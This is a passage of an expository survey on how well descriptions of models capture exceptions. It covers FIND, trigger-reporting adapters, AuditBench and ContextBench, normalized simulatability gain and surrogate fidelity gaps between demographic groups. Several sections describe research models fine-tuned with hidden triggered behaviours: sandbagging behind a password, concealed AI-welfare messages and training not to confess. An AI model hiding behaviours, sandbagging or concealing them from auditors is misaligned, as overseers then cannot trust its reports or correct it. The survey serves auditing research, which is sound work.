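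The prose test on the altered look-ups has ten items, two of them from the altered region. If the capitals program is described as "returns the capital", the judge should get the other eight right, so a description that leaves out South America can still score 8 out of 10. It may score higher, because the two wrong pairs in each item come from other functions. If one is about a gemstone and the other about a river, the judge can pick "Peru, undefined" just because Peru is a country.

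Consistent with this, the agents scored slightly higher on average on the altered look-ups than on the unaltered ones, even though they almost never found the alteration. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest this is because the test tolerates vague descriptions. They also had GPT-4 compare descriptions directly with the true rule, but it rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with "except in South America" added.

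The design still makes missed exceptions easier to detect. Two items in ten is about three times South America's share of the world's countries, so missing the exception lowers the score more than it would in a random sample. The agents also had to fill in a separate field for any region where the rule fails, which lets a tester check for the exception without relying on the overall score. The researchers suggest adding more items from the altered region if the main aim is to test whether describers find it.

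### Conditions trained into language models

More recent benchmarks use a language model as the target. Researchers *fine-tune* it (train it further on chosen examples) to behave oddly under some condition, often called a trigger. A complete description has to give both the behaviour and the condition.

The planted condition also needs checking, because a model may learn to show the behaviour all the time, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out. Researchers can check this by measuring how often the behaviour appears on prompts with and without the trigger. If the two rates are equally high, the model didn't learn the condition, and a describer is right to leave it out.

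Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tested the behaviour and the condition separately. They fine-tuned 4,760 models, each to bring up its own hidden topic only when the user's message opens with a code that starts with a random three-digit trigger. One model works references to NBA basketball into its replies if the code starts with 432, and otherwise replies like a normal assistant. The team used all but 100 of the models to train an *adapter*, a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model report what its fine-tuning taught it.

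On the 100 held-out models, the reported topics scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for one base model, against 1.21 when the researchers asked the model without the adapter. They then trained another adapter to report the three digits instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 right, and neither did the adapters for the other four base models. This is no better than guessing, which would be right about once in a thousand tries.

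Goel and colleagues suggest that reporting a trigger may be inherently harder than reporting a topic, though they call this explanation partly speculative. A model only has to set off some version of the behaviour to report its topic, but to report the trigger it has to work backwards from whatever detects the trigger to the trigger itself. They compare this to a program that returns "yes" only when a scrambled form of the input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that "yes" is a possible output, but finding an input that produces it is very hard.

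These adapters describe the exceptional behaviour but not when it occurs, whereas FIND's agents described the majority pattern and left out the exception. "Talks about basketball" is useful to an auditor who had no idea what to look for, but someone who took it as a description of the model would be wrong about nearly every conversation that doesn't contain the code.

Other benchmarks give credit for the behaviour alone. The evaluation in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* covers seven planted behaviours and a control with nothing hidden. One model, trained on poisoned fish recipes, gives harmful advice when a prompt mentions sea-related topics. Its answer key is "I give harmful, dangerous or unethical advice", with no mention of fish or the sea. A prompt counts as a hit if any of five sampled self-reports matches the key. The paper's method averaged 66% across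 the eight settings, against 39% for the adapter from *Introspection Adapters*. The paper acknowledges that it scores only the behaviour, and that correct reports from both methods often invent a condition. For example, one report gave a user's greeting in Spanish as the trigger for a switch to French, when the real trigger was a rare marker in the prompt.

The grading instructions in *Introspection Adapters* tell the grader to accept descriptions with the wrong scope. In one worked example, a model withholds information when users might harm animals, and the grader should accept the prediction that the model will bring up animal welfare on every possible subject. In another, a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on number theory, and "I sandbag on math problems" counts as correct.

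The same study shows that a report can count as successful while omitting the condition that triggers the behaviour. Its researchers fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally on plain text. In an average of 57.8% of runs, one of the five final guesses captured the behaviour, and seven of the nine models had at least one success. But the self-reports never mentioned a cipher. An auditor who checked such a report with ordinary harmful requests would see the model refuse them, and might conclude that the report was false.

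*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further trained not to confess it. Some of the behaviours are conditional. For example, one model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and then makes ten predictions. It succeeds if a language-model judge decides that any of them captures the true behaviour. The scoring does not penalise wrong predictions or assess separately whether the agent identified the condition.

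With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%, and *Introspection Adapters* reports 59% on the same benchmark. These figures combine conditional and unconditional behaviours, so they don't show how often the agent worked out when a behaviour occurs.

In one case, an agent did find a planted condition. The target model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An agent that could only chat with the target rarely discovered this. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a tool that makes the target write the user's side of a conversation, and the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This in effect revealed the trigger, so the agent only had to test it, which it did by comparing how the target treated people from different AI labs. It identified the behaviour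 in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

*ContextBench* (2025) scores finding the trigger separately from causing the behaviour, although the methods it tests search for input text and don't write descriptions. In one task, a secret password makes a model sandbag. The trigger score is the share of the password's words that a method finds, so finding one word out of three scores a third. A separate test puts the text the method found in front of science questions and measures whether the model does worse. Two search methods couldn't find passwords of more than one token, but the text they found still caused some sandbagging. A score for the behaviour alone would have given them partial credit and hidden their failure to find the password.

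### When the answer key is another description

Instead of planting an exception, a tester can use human experts' existing description of part of a model as the answer key and check whether an agent reaches the same conclusion. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found it to be a weak test.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explained the components of a *circuit*, a group of attention heads and other parts of a model that together carry out one task. The test used six published circuit analyses, in which experts had sorted the components into two to seven groups and described what each group does. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the experts' descriptions. The agent looked competitive on this measure, but GPT-5 only had to pick the closest description from a short list, so an explanation could match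 while leaving out every exception.

The experts' descriptions can also be incomplete. One published analysis calls an attention head a "previous-token" head, which means it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may fit better on the task the experts were studying, but as a general description it is wrong more often than right. Because the agent is graded against the experts' descriptions, it could score lower for reporting the head's mixed behaviour than for repeating the less accurate label.

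Agreement may also come from memory. For one well-known circuit, which identifies who receives something in sentences like "John gave a drink to", Claude could list the components and their roles without running any experiments. To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy held up fairly well until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent therefore depended on the evidence to some extent, but its accuracy may have held up at lower noise either because it remembered the answers or because it could still see the pattern. Models may also remember planted exceptions once they are public, and FIND's functions have been online since 2023.

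Scoring by agreement with the experts also doesn't reward a careful search. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component and wrote new prompts to test whether its hypotheses held beyond the original examples, which could reveal an exception. It scored about the same as a simpler system that read one fixed set of results and answered once.

Haklay and colleagues propose, as a proof of concept, a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping parts of their weights should barely change the model's output. They measure this change over 40 examples of the task and check whether heads that the agent grouped together are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The test evaluates only the grouping, so adding a missing exception to a description would change the score only if it also changed the grouping.

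## How much of the score could have been earned without the description?

People can often predict a model well without reading a description of it. Anyone who has seen the capitals program answer "Paris" for France will probably guess that it returns capitals. Description A, "Returns the capital", has an agreement rate of 93.8%, but it doesn't improve anyone's predictions because it adds nothing to that guess.

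*Simulatability* is how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's outputs. To find out what the explanation contributes, a tester compares how well a simulator predicts those outputs with and without it. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, it first sees how the model answered one question, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of that question.

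The informative inputs are those where the simulator would have guessed the model's behaviour wrong without the explanation. On the rest, the explanation can only leave a correct guess unchanged or make it wrong.

### Good scores from class names alone

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured how well simulators do when given almost no information about the target. The simulators were four open language models with up to 15 billion parameters, and the targets were text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. The researchers chose test texts that each classifier had labelled half correctly and half wrongly, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score about 0.5.

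In the version of the test that gave the simulator the least information, it saw the task and the class names, but no explanation and no examples of the classifier's answers. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if it matched all of the classifier's correct answers, it must also have matched at least 40% of the errors to reach 0.7. It had no information about those errors, so the most likely reason is that the same texts are hard for both models to classify. For example, both might mistake annoyance for anger.

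Adding explanations changed little. Poché and colleagues tried lists of concepts that the classifier uses, lists of influential words, and written justifications. Three of the four simulators showed small gains, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern. The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, simulators averaged 0.712 both with a method that associated "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth" and with one that listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist".

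These results could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators didn't use it. It may have been easier for the simulators to do the classification task themselves than to predict another classifier's output. On film reviews, they gave the true label nearly every time, whatever else was in the prompt, so they predicted almost none of the classifier's errors. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's output, even when their own answer differed, generally lowered their scores.

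Explanations helped most on a set of texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. This fits the idea that simulators rely on their own knowledge when a task is easy. But Poché and colleagues tested only fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, and larger simulators might make better use of the same explanations.

### Explanations that leak the labels

Hiding the class names can stop a simulator from simply doing the task. The simulator then has to choose between labels like "Class_0" and "Class_1", using the examples and explanations to learn what they mean. Without any examples or explanations, it should do no better than chance.

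Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. They wrote a deliberately empty explanation that gives the name of the predicted class as the reason for the prediction. With visible names, it amounts to "the classifier chose surgeon because of surgeon", but with hidden names it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the simulator can go back to classifying the texts itself. In the tests with hidden names, this explanation scored higher than every real method, although it contains nothing about how the classifier decides or where it goes wrong.

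Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "performs operations" reveals the class "surgeon" almost as clearly as the name does. The researchers recommend always including an empty explanation of this kind in the comparison. If a real explanation scores no higher than the empty one, its score may come entirely from leaked labels.

### Testing on the model's mistakes

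Poché and colleagues also over-sampled the model's errors, and they advise testers to do the same. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a simulator that always gives the true label scores 90% on a random sample, so even a perfect description can add only 10 points. On a sample that is half errors, the same simulator scores 50%, and a perfect description adds 50 points.

*Conditional fidelity* is fidelity measured on only one subset of the inputs. The score on a balanced sample is the average of two conditional fidelities, one for the texts that the classifier gets right and one for the texts it gets wrong. Reporting the two separately is more informative, because an average of 0.7 could mean that the simulator predicted all of the classifier's correct answers and 40% of its errors, or 70% of each.

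A model's errors are only a rough substitute for its exceptions. The results with class names alone suggest that outsiders can anticipate some errors. A model can also depart from its usual pattern and still be right. A tester could instead pick the inputs where the simulator guessed wrong without the description. That would target surprising behaviour directly, but it would leave out every case where the description turns a correct guess into a wrong one.

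### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a score that takes the simulator's starting point into account. Their *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is the improvement in the simulator's accuracy, divided by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation made no overall difference to accuracy, and a negative value means that it reduced accuracy. For the capitals program, suppose that a simulator with no description always predicts the capital.

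| Description | Countries right (of 195) | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | | |
| A: "Returns the capital" | 183 | 0 points | 0 |
| B: warns about all of the Americas south of the United States | 174 | −4.6 points | −0.75 |
| Complete: warns about South America only | 195 | 6.2 points | 1 |

Here, leaving out the exception reduces NSG from 1 to 0, but this depends on the simulator already predicting the majority pattern without the description. If the simulator starts out less accurate, a description can get a high NSG by stating only the common pattern. For example, if the simulator started at 50% accuracy, description A would raise it to 93.8%, an NSG of 0.88.

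Mayne and colleagues used NSG to test how well language models explain their own decisions. They turned records from seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models, the simulators, then predicted its answer to a second question based on a similar record. In most datasets, the second record was a real one that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions.

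All 18 models' explanations helped on average, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the simulators' average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so

NSG = (82.05 − 72.50) / (100 − 72.50) = 9.55 / 27.50 ≈ 34.7%

On balance, the explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors. Even perfect explanations couldn't have removed all of them, because the models don't always answer the same question the same way. The researchers estimated that this noise limits the NSG to about 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so noise accounts for only part of the shortfall.

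### What the gain consists of

Any sensible account of why an answer is plausible would produce some of the gain. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the original gain.

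Hong and Roth found something similar for questions about Wikipedia passages. Giving the simulator a Llama 3 model's step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy at predicting that model's answers by 24.0 points, and its accuracy at predicting two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

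The explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues also reduced a bias in the simulators, which predicted too often that the models would change their answers. When a model had kept its answer, the simulator gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. The researchers see this as a benefit of the explanations, but some of that benefit requires no insight into a model's reasoning. A simulator told only to predict fewer changes would probably make fewer of these errors too.

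This matters for exceptions because an average gain could come entirely from cases where the model's answer stays the same. For gpt-oss-20b, explanations improved accuracy by 17.2 points on unchanged answers but by only 10.9 points overall. If the models kept their answers in more than about 63% of the pairs, explanations must have lowered the simulator's accuracy on the changed answers.

### Explanations that mislead every simulator

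NSG is a net figure, so it can be the same for an explanation method that never makes a correct prediction wrong and one that often does. Out of 1,000 predictions about GPT-5.2, about 275 were wrong without the explanations and 180 with them. The explanations could have corrected 95 predictions and made none worse, or corrected 195 and made 100 correct ones wrong.

Hong and Roth give an example of a correct prediction that became wrong after the simulator read the model's reasoning. The model was asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür and answered El Temür, which the simulator at first predicted. The simulator then read the model's reasoning about an earlier question, which mentioned El Temür only as the supposed poisoner of someone else, and changed its prediction to "no answer".

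Mayne and colleagues counted the pairs on which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation, and they call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.2, these pairs account for more than two-fifths of the errors the simulators still made with explanations.

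The label may be too harsh for some of these cases. The definition doesn't require any of the simulators to have been right beforehand, so it includes explanations that merely failed to correct a shared mistake. A model that answers inconsistently could also make a reasonable explanation look misleading.

In one of a set of trolley problems, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the model to go straight again when the men and women changed places, but it swerved into the men.

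The stated principle fits the first answer but not the second, even though the two questions differ only in gender. "Avoids killing the women" might have been a better description, but two answers aren't enough to establish that, especially since GPT-5.2 answered each question only once. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Such failures are hard to see in the overall scores. Across all the models, NSG averaged 42.8% on the diabetes questions but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an overall NSG of 33.7%, close to GPT-5.2's, but scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, where its explanations made the simulators' predictions worse.

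Results also differ between smaller subsets of the data. In the questions about breast cancer recurrence, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the second patient's radiation therapy differed from the first's. In the questions about income, changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference to the rate. Mayne and colleagues describe NSG as an average-case measure and warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

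### Stronger simulators and stranger behaviour

The size of a gain also depends on which simulator reads the explanation. In the same study, the three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points of accuracy and the two stronger ones gained about 5. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement narrows the gap, but the weaker simulators still had NSGs of roughly 33% to 36%, compared with roughly 23% for the stronger ones.

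Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from earlier the same year, reports a similar pattern for yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and a stronger one's by about 0.15. The gains also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. When they added relevant facts, the stronger simulator was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one, so it had less to gain.

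A strong simulator can even do worse with an explanation than without one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of surprising behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt to see what made the behaviour more or less common.

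In one conversation, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

A simulator then read the conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would make a large difference to the behaviour. The researchers counted an edit as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was 15 points or less. They left out edits in between, and had language models filter out behaviours that seemed to have no coherent cause.

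The researchers gave five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, the explanations that two Qwen models had given for their own behaviour. These made no difference to any of the simulators. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on the investigators' reports, the models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but hurt the strongest. The trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so believing those claims was more likely to make their predictions worse.

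A study of these explanations would therefore report a gain if it used only weak simulators and a loss if it used only strong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. Explaining a yes-or-no decision about a structured record may be easier than explaining odd behaviour in an open-ended conversation. The odd behaviour is also closer to what an auditor wants to know. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that self-explanations work for ordinary behaviour and fail for exceptions.

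The researchers ran the same test on three tools that read a model's activations, one of which supplies descriptions of active sparse-autoencoder features. None of the tools helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone. Their output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool describes activations in prose, and its output explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

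### When the model becomes more predictable

NSG can fall even when simulators given the explanation become more accurate. This happened in *Self-CTRL*, which trains models to explain their own behaviour. *Self-CTRL* asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for rules about which requests it refuses, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without those rules. One version of the training changed Llama's explanations to match its behaviour, and another changed its behaviour to match its explanations.

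| Training | Accuracy without the rules | Accuracy with the rules | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | about 71% | −0.09 |
| Explanations | 73.2% | about 95% | 0.81 |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | about 72% | −0.29 |

(The accuracies with the rules follow from the other two columns by the NSG formula.)

Training the explanations worked very well, but training the behaviour made the NSG much worse. Accuracy with the rules rose slightly, from about 71% to 72%, but the main change was that the model became easier to predict without them. The untrained rules were vague, and learning to follow them pushed the model towards the cautious behaviour that an outsider would expect anyway. The researchers add that the model may also have failed to apply its rules to unfamiliar requests.

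The lower score correctly measures what a reader gains from the rules, because someone who already expects cautious behaviour has less to learn from them. But using it to compare how faithful the rules are before and after training is misleading, because the baseline has changed. If outsiders can predict a model perfectly without the rules, NSG is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

In the same project, Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all of the training requests. There were too few refusals to show which rule about them was right, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. The researchers recommend adding requests close to the boundary between compliance and refusal, but they expect that their method may still miss rare behaviours.

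## Does average fidelity hide where rule-based surrogates fail?

Rules about a model can come from the model itself, or a computer can fit them by treating the model as a *black box*, which means using only its inputs and outputs. A tester can run the resulting surrogate, such as a small decision tree, and compare it with the black box directly, without a simulator.

### How a surrogate is grown

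Craven and Shavlik graded each of their decision trees by how often it agreed with its neural network. Their algorithm, Trepan, builds the tree from the top down:

1. Trepan runs the network on the training examples to get its answers.
2. At each unfinished branch, it generates extra examples that belong there and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing the next test.
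3. It extends the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the estimated agreement there.
4. It stops splitting a branch once it is confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs there. It stops altogether at 15 tests.

The extra examples in step 2 help with exceptions, because even a branch that few training cases reach gets a thousand examples. But step 3 puts the common pattern first. A branch that half the inputs reach, with 10% of them wrong, has a value of 0.05. A branch that only 3% reach, with all of them wrong, has a value of 0.03, so Trepan gets to it later, and the 15 tests may have run out by then. Step 4 can also leave out an exception. If the capitals program failed only on Peru, Trepan could stop at "returns the capital", which is right for 99.5%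 of countries.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, plots a lift-control network's estimates of how good its possible actions are, separating the situations where the tree agrees with the network from those where it doesn't. Plots like these can help distinguish near-ties between actions from serious mistakes, which an agreement rate counts equally.

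Later researchers often didn't report fidelity at all. Bonasera and Carrizosa found that researchers who extract rules from tree ensembles compare methods by how well the rules predict real outcomes, and neglect fidelity.

### When the black box rarely gives one answer

Balagopalan and colleagues trained two black-box models to predict which patients would die in intensive care. The logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, and the neural network predicted it for 92%. A surrogate with the single rule "every patient survives" would agree with the first model on 96% of patients and with the second on 92%, but it would miss every death they predicted.

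AUC reveals this surrogate's failure because it measures whether the surrogate gives higher risks to patients the black box expects to die than to those it expects to survive. A surrogate that predicts every patient will survive scores 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers' decision tree for the neural network scored 73.4%, so it had learned something about the predicted deaths but was far from reproducing them.

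### Fidelity for different groups

Besides the intensive-care data, the study used three other data sets to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 (from census records), whether law students will pass the bar exam and whether criminal defendants will re-offend. The researchers trained both kinds of black box on each of the four data sets, without giving them anyone's sex or race, and then applied four explanation methods.

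Two of the methods, a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), are global, meaning that one surrogate imitates the black box on everyone. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input. The other two methods, LIME and SHAP, are local, meaning that they fit a new linear surrogate for each person. A local method's fidelity is the share of people whose surrogate agrees with the black box about them. Only the decision tree is made of rules, but the same measures apply to all four methods.

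Balagopalan and colleagues define two measures of unequal fidelity:

- The *maximum fidelity gap from average* is the average fidelity over everyone minus the fidelity for the worst-described group.
- The *mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups* is the absolute difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups.

The table gives both gaps in percentage points of agreement for the neural networks, with the maximum gap from average first.

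| Data set (groups) | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (2, by sex) | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Bar exam (5, by race) | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care (2, by sex) | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Re-offending (2, by race) | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

The paper's introduction reports fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups, and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 21% figure is LIME's result on the bar exam. The 7% figure is lower than some of the gaps in the paper's results, such as LIME's 20.6 points on income. The agreement gaps between groups were mostly smaller for the logistic regressions, at no more than 4.5 points.

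The worst-described group can be the majority. With two groups, the gap between average fidelity and the worse-described group's fidelity equals the gap between the two groups multiplied by the better-described group's share of the data. For LIME on income, these gaps were 6.9 and 20.6, so women, the better-described group, made up about a third of the records and men about two-thirds. LIME's higher fidelity for women raised the average above the men's score.

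The bar-exam gaps are less certain. The test set had only about 2,000 students in five groups, and with groups this small, the lowest score will often be low partly by chance. The results also depend on how often the black box predicts failure. About 95% of the students passed, and networks trained on the raw data predicted failure for fewer than 1%. The researchers therefore repeated the failing students' records until those records made up half the training data. Without this step, the decision tree's mean gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 3.9 points when measured by agreement, but rose from 5.8 to 21.7 when measured by AUC. AUC is unstable with so few predicted failures, so the 21.7 is a rough figure. Still, the groups looked more equal by agreement when predicted failures were too rare to affect it much.

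When SHAP used every input, its fidelity was 100% for every group, because the method guarantees that its surrogate matches the black box on the person it explains. The lack of gaps is therefore no evidence of a good explanation. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted SHAP to fewer inputs, which makes explanations easier to read.

### Can a surrogate reveal an unfair black box?

People also use surrogates to check whether a black box treats groups differently. One measure is the *demographic parity gap*, the average output for one group minus the average output for the other. If a black box approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the gap is 20 points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

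surrogate's parity gap = black box's parity gap + (mean error for men − mean error for women)

where an error is the surrogate's output minus the black box's. To prove it, write each of the surrogate's outputs as the black box's output plus an error. Averaging within each group and subtracting the two averages then gives the formula.

A surrogate can agree with the black box equally often for two groups and still give the wrong picture of fairness. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals both lower the agreement rate, but they have opposite effects on a group's approval rate. Suppose the black box approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the surrogate differs only by refusing ten of the approved men and approving ten of the refused women. It agrees with the black box on 90% of each group, so there is no fidelity gap, but it approves 50 men and 50 women, which makes the black box look perfectly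 fair.

A surrogate's agreement with a model can also differ widely between groups when its mean error does not. On the income data, LIME's agreement with the neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but its mean errors differed by only 0.8 points. Its explanations would therefore have given nearly the right difference between the network's average outputs for men and women, despite being much less reliable for individual men than for individual women.

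### What retraining repaired

Balagopalan and colleagues tried two ways of training better surrogates. LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of a person's record. In the robust version, they fitted the model once, gave more weight to the copies it got wrong, and fitted it again. For the neural networks, this reduced the AUC gaps on three of the four data sets but not on the re-offending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

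For the decision trees, the researchers repeated the records of smaller groups until every group was the same size. This didn't reliably help, and on the intensive care data with logistic regression it made the gap substantially larger, possibly because repeating a small group's records does little to improve fidelity for a larger group that the tree describes worse. Neither kind of retraining significantly changed overall fidelity, so the average would not have shown where the gaps had shrunk or grown.

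Making the black box fairer narrowed the gap more. The researchers trained a network on the bar-exam data and penalised it when a second network correctly guessed students' race from its predictions. When this network replaced an ordinary one trained on the same unbalanced data, the decision tree's gap fell from 3.9 points to 0.8 by agreement and from 21.7 to 7.0 by AUC. But the fairer network did not predict the exam results well, with an AUC of only 62.4%.

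The study also simulated an admissions officer who sees a black box's prediction about each applicant, along with an explanation. The researchers kept average fidelity at 85% and varied the fidelity gap between men and women. Larger gaps led to larger differences between the sexes in how often the officer decided correctly. Scaled up to about 60,000 applicants a year, the simulation produced over 200 wrong decisions due to unequal explanations.

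This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. When the black box was right, the officer decided correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When it was wrong, the officer did slightly better with a poor explanation (68%) than with a good one (65%). Since the black box was usually right, the group with worse explanations was bound to receive worse decisions. The researchers took the percentages from a user study about beer reviews and say that only studies with real users can confirm the effect.

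### Why some groups are harder to describe

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used LIME and simulated records for two groups to look for properties of the data that cause fidelity gaps. They varied one property at a time and recorded the largest gap between the groups.

| What the researchers varied | Largest gap |
|---|---|
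| The outcome depends on the inputs differently in each group | 27.6 points |
| One group's training data covers only part of its real range | 4.5 points |
| One group is rare in the training data | 1.6 points |
| The black box lacks a relevant input | 1.6 points |

A group's rarity therefore mattered much less than whether it followed a different pattern. When the neural network wasn't given each person's group, the gap was about 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. The gaps were also much smaller for logistic regression. A linear surrogate can easily approximate a linear black box, but it may miss a group-specific pattern that a neural network has learned.

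The same study trained the black boxes on census records with equal numbers of men and women, and gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points remained. This fits the earlier failure of balanced training, although that experiment balanced the data for decision trees instead.

### Rules that allow exceptions

Some rules come with a stated error rate. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced a way to explain one prediction with a short rule that is nearly always sufficient for it. The rule must apply to the input being explained and have high estimated precision, with 95% as the default.

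A rule that has to match the model on only 95% of the inputs it covers can be wrong on the other 5%, and those errors may all fall in a single subgroup. The rule makes no prediction about inputs it doesn't cover, so the model's behaviour on them can't lower the rule's score.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, searched for exceptions with logic instead of sampling. They translated a model made of many small decision trees into logical constraints, then used a solver to look for any possible input that fits the rule but gets a different prediction. Such a counterexample existed for more than 99% of the explained predictions on two of their five data sets, and for more than 80% on two others.

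One example is a model that classifies animals. To explain why it calls a pit viper a reptile, the anchor method produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the original data also fits this rule, but the model calls it an amphibian. The logical method found a rule with no exceptions, "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which has six conditions instead of four.

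A single counterexample doesn't refute a claim of 95% precision, however, because the rule might fail on only one input in a million. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how often such rules fail. They used small neural networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, which can be written as logical formulas. A counting program estimated how many possible inputs fit each rule, and how many of those get the answer the rule predicts. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule's estimated precision over the whole input space.

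They did this for 300 predictions on each of three data sets. The anchor method's own precision estimates averaged about 99%. The table shows the average difference between those estimates and the counts. An input is nearby if it fits the rule and differs from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

| Data set | All possible inputs | Nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 13 points | 8 points |
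| Re-offending | 25 points | 21 points |
| Income | 34 points | 20 points |

On the income data, a rule with a stated precision of 99% was right on only about 65% of the inputs it covered. But the 65% figure weights every combination of features equally, including ones that hardly ever occur, such as a census record that lists someone as both female and a husband. The rule could be much more precise on ordinary census records. The stated precision is an average over the inputs that the anchor method samples, so it can be far too high for other inputs even when it is correct for those.

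### Several criteria at once

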